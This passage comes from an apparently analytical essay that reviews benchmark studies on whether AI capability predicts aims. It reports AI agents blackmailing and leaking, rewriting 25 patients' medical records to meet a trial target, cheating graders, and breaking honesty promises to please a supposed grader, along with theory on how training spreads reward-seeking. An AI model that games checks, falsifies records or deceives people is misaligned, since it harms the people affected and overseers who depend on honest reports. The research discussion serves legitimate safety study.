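The average correlation is close to zero only because the positive and negative ones nearly cancel out. Correlations from such small groups are also unreliable, since four models would fall into perfectly reversed order by chance one time in 24.

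Models with similar knowledge scores could behave very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. This suggests that something other than knowledge strongly affects behavior, and developers' training choices are an obvious candidate. But the comparison can't show that those choices caused the difference, and knowledge tests don't measure planning or tool use.

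The direction of the correlation also depended on the kind of bad behaviour. When Wang and colleagues tested models with prompts designed to get round their safeguards and draw out harmful answers, more capable models resisted somewhat better (ρ = +0.34 across 41 models). Wang and colleagues are independent researchers who wanted to know whether developers can rely on a single safety score when choosing a model. Their question doesn't depend on the orthogonality thesis, so their result is reasonably good outside evidence.

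### Staying within the task

In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do what a task requires and nothing else. They took 89 computing tasks from a standard test called Terminal-Bench and removed a necessary detail from the user's instructions for each. They put the detail somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a comment in a file, and placed an irrelevant instruction beside it, for example to create an extra file or log the session. A well-behaved agent would use the detail and ignore the irrelevant instruction.

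They gave each agent two scores:

- **Cue utilisation (*U*):** how often the agent completed the task after seeing the clue, counting only tasks it could solve with full instructions.
- **Distraction resistance (*R*):** how often it ignored the irrelevant instruction after seeing it.

The task alignment score is the product of two rates, *U* and *R*. GPT-5.5 solved 73% of the original tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70%, but their alignment scores were 23% (0.85 × 0.27) and 72% (0.77 × 0.94). Because the score is a product, GPT-5.5's 23% is not the share of attempts in which it behaved properly.

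| Agent | Original tasks solved | Cue utilisation | Distraction resistance | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| GLM-5 | 53% | 66% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45% | 63% | 24% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 64% | 28% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 57% | 34% | 20% |
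| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 61% | 45% | 28% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

These figures imply a rank correlation of about −0.06 between the share of original tasks solved and task alignment. Of the two parts of the alignment score, cue utilisation, which depends more on skill, has a correlation of about +0.70 with the share of tasks solved, while distraction resistance, which depends more on restraint, has one of about −0.22. With only ten agents, the overall correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.6.

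Mavali and colleagues work at a German computer security centre and at research institutes in Tübingen. They wanted agents that can tell useful instructions from irrelevant ones, which is a practical problem whether or not AI threatens humanity.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) also measured "task alignment", but used the term to mean a model's ability to work out what a user wants from a vague request. A simulated user might begin by saying "I need something to keep him busy" when the real task was to buy a toy digger. The model could ask questions first, and the researchers then checked how highly it ranked the right task among 15 candidates.

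Across 14 models, capability explained 43% of the variation in these rankings on professional tasks and 50% on Terminal-Bench. These are equivalent to correlations of about 0.66 and 0.71, both stronger than either overall correlation in Wang and colleagues' blackmail test. At first sight, this is evidence against the independence of capability and aims.

But working out what someone wants is mostly an ability, and a fraudster needs it as much as a good assistant does. In a small shopping test by Dai and colleagues at Stanford, people found the right product 48% of the time, more often than any of the models. When the models read those people's conversations, their median success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models' main weakness was therefore in asking useful questions, and the study gives no reason to think they were indifferent to what the user wanted. The researchers were trying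 to make assistants more useful, not testing a theory about machines' goals.

### Breaking rules to meet a target

A model's priorities are easier to see when its target conflicts with a rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 jobs in which breaking a rule could help them reach a target. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax M2.7 called the other patients' results "data entry errors" and rewrote 25 medical records.

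The share of runs with serious violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The McGill-led team also compared newer models with older ones from the same product families. Violations became more common in four families and less common in five. Only two increases were clearly larger than chance would explain. The rate rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between the older GPT model and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between the older Grok model and Grok 4.20. If the newer versions were generally more capable, greater capability did not reliably improve or worsen conduct.

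Eleven of the 12 models broke rules, and when the researchers later asked them to assess what they had done, seven of the 11 judged at least 82% of their own violations unethical. These seven resemble the amoralist, who can say what is right but isn't moved by it. But judging a finished record is easier than noticing a problem in the middle of a job, so some violations may have come from inattention.

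A more recent test is more encouraging about the leading models. Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup, measured how often agents cheated to pass a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. These OpenAI and Anthropic models are among the most capable available, so cheating does not simply increase with capability. Their developers may also have worked harder to prevent it, the confound described above.

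### Why conduct is not a final goal

All these tests measure behavior, and the same behavior can have different causes. An agent that creates an unnecessary file because of an instruction in a comment may have no unusual aim. Mavali and colleagues found that agents often completed the user's task and also carried out the irrelevant instruction, which looks more like excessive obedience than a competing goal.

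An agent's behavior can also change when its final goal probably has not. Li, Fung and colleagues gave models two very similar jobs that involved checking experimental results against a statistical threshold. The models committed serious violations 66.7% of the time when the report was for a journal submission, but 4.5% of the time when it was for a grant renewal. It seems unlikely that their final goal differed between the two jobs.

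Good behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of a model's aims. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects the examiner to reward it. To find out what the model is pursuing, researchers have to change what it expects and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Signs of convergence

Some evidence suggests that more capable models have more similar preferences. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), a paper led by the Center for AI Safety, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, and their choices were more similar from one model to another. If that pattern holds generally, a model's size partly predicts its preferences, contrary to the independence claim.

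One possible reason is that companies train their models on much of the same text. Larger models may learn the attitudes common in that text more accurately, and so give similar answers. A model's choices in a questionnaire may also differ from what it does when it is carrying out a task.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that training changes what guides a model's actions. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. The model may learn to do the work well, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards good work, both kinds of model behave identically.

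To tell them apart, the team took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run aimed at capability, before any safety training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The documents for another copy reversed the two preferences. The team then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

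| Stage of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version cared much more about the grader's supposed preferences, or at least acted as if it did. The team also invented preferences about trivial details of coding style. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while the influence of the other authorities changed comparatively little.

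These were stages of one model, so differences between companies can't explain the trend. The trend may not hold for every kind of training, and the strength of the effect varied between tests. Safety training might also reduce the effect before a model reaches the public.

Another experiment suggests that reward-seeking can be confined to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work at Anthropic by Richard Qi and colleagues, who deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that encouraged cheating. The model then cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help ordinary users with a terrorist plot. It would agree to such requests if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. Unlike in emergent misalignment, the bad behaviour didn't spread beyond graded situations, so it might be a habit the model has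 when graded rather than a goal it pursues everywhere.

Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI ran the o3 study. Like Mazeika's, it comes from inside the AI risk community or close to it. The community has therefore produced some of the best evidence against the strongest version of its own thesis. This makes it less likely that the community is simply biased in favour of the thesis, although evidence of reward-seeking also gives people another reason to worry about AI.

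### How training could select aims

Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful answers more likely. Anything that often accompanies success can become more common too, even if the grader ignores it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to explain how a trait spreads through a population. For a trait that one can identify from the answer alone, the equation is

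Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *T* is the average amount of the trait in the model's answers, *s* is the amount in a particular answer, and *ω* is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. If training tends to raise the probability of answers with more of the trait, the covariance is positive and *T* increases.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. Of every 100 answers, 40 are flattering and correct, 10 are flattering and wrong, 20 are plain and correct, and 30 are plain and wrong. A training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and that of each wrong answer by 0.7. The share of flattering answers becomes

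(40 × 1.2) + (10 × 0.7) = 55%

Flattery has risen by five percentage points, though the grader rewarded only correctness.

Soubki and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model eventually followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. It had learned to copy the suggestion, which was easier than doing the arithmetic. The researchers work in applied mathematics at Cambridge, but they present the result as a contribution to AI safety, so it only partly counts as evidence from outside the AI risk community.

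Reward-seeking could spread in the same way, and varied training may help it spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes mathematically how training makes traits more or less common. Teun van der Weij wrote it with colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader will reward.

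Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts. If they all involve one game, a trick that works only in that game can help in all 10,000. If they are spread evenly over 100 games, a trick specific to one game can help in only 100, but a habit of working out what will score well can still help in all 10,000.

Training can reinforce reward-seeking only if the model already does it sometimes. *Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, explores this with a toy mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it is rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is, the more variety this takes. Real AI models may behave differently.

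If developers give their most capable models the most varied training, those models could be the most likely to seek reward. A model's capability would then be evidence of its aims, because the same training produced both.

Developers can push the other way. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses another simplified system to illustrate how a model's starting dispositions affect which traits training amplifies. Companies that prepare their models differently might therefore get different results from similar training. OpenAI has also tried rewarding honesty, fairness and concern for human wellbeing during reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, this was a small part of the training but improved the model's results on 44 of 53 behaviour tests.

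These improvements offer limited reassurance because they may not reflect the model's aims. A model that had learned to seek graders' approval would also do well on many of those tests. The same doubt applies to the low rates of cheating that Gray Swan found, since a reward-seeking model would avoid cheating if it expected the examiner to penalise it.

### Convergence without morality

Suppose 80% of the most capable models pursue reward for its own sake, compared with 10% of all models. High capability would then be strong evidence about a model's goal, so the independence claim would be false. The possibility claim would be unaffected, because capable agents with other goals could still exist. The buildability claim might also hold, if a different kind of training could produce equally capable models with other goals.

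This would not help a moral realist who hopes that intelligent machines will discover what is right and do it. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and usually broke it when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. A model moved by the moral importance of keeping promises should not change its behaviour so easily. To support Railton's suggestion that moral sensitivity and general learning have a common root, more capable models would have to keep their promises more often, whatever the grader preferred.

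Even the case against independence depends on why a model wants to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that value reward for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification. Their test counts both as reward-seekers. Models of the second kind could all seek reward while having very different final goals, much as Bostrom expects agents with different goals to seek resources. A model that wanted paperclips and one that wanted birdsong might both break the promise, and the test could not distinguish them.
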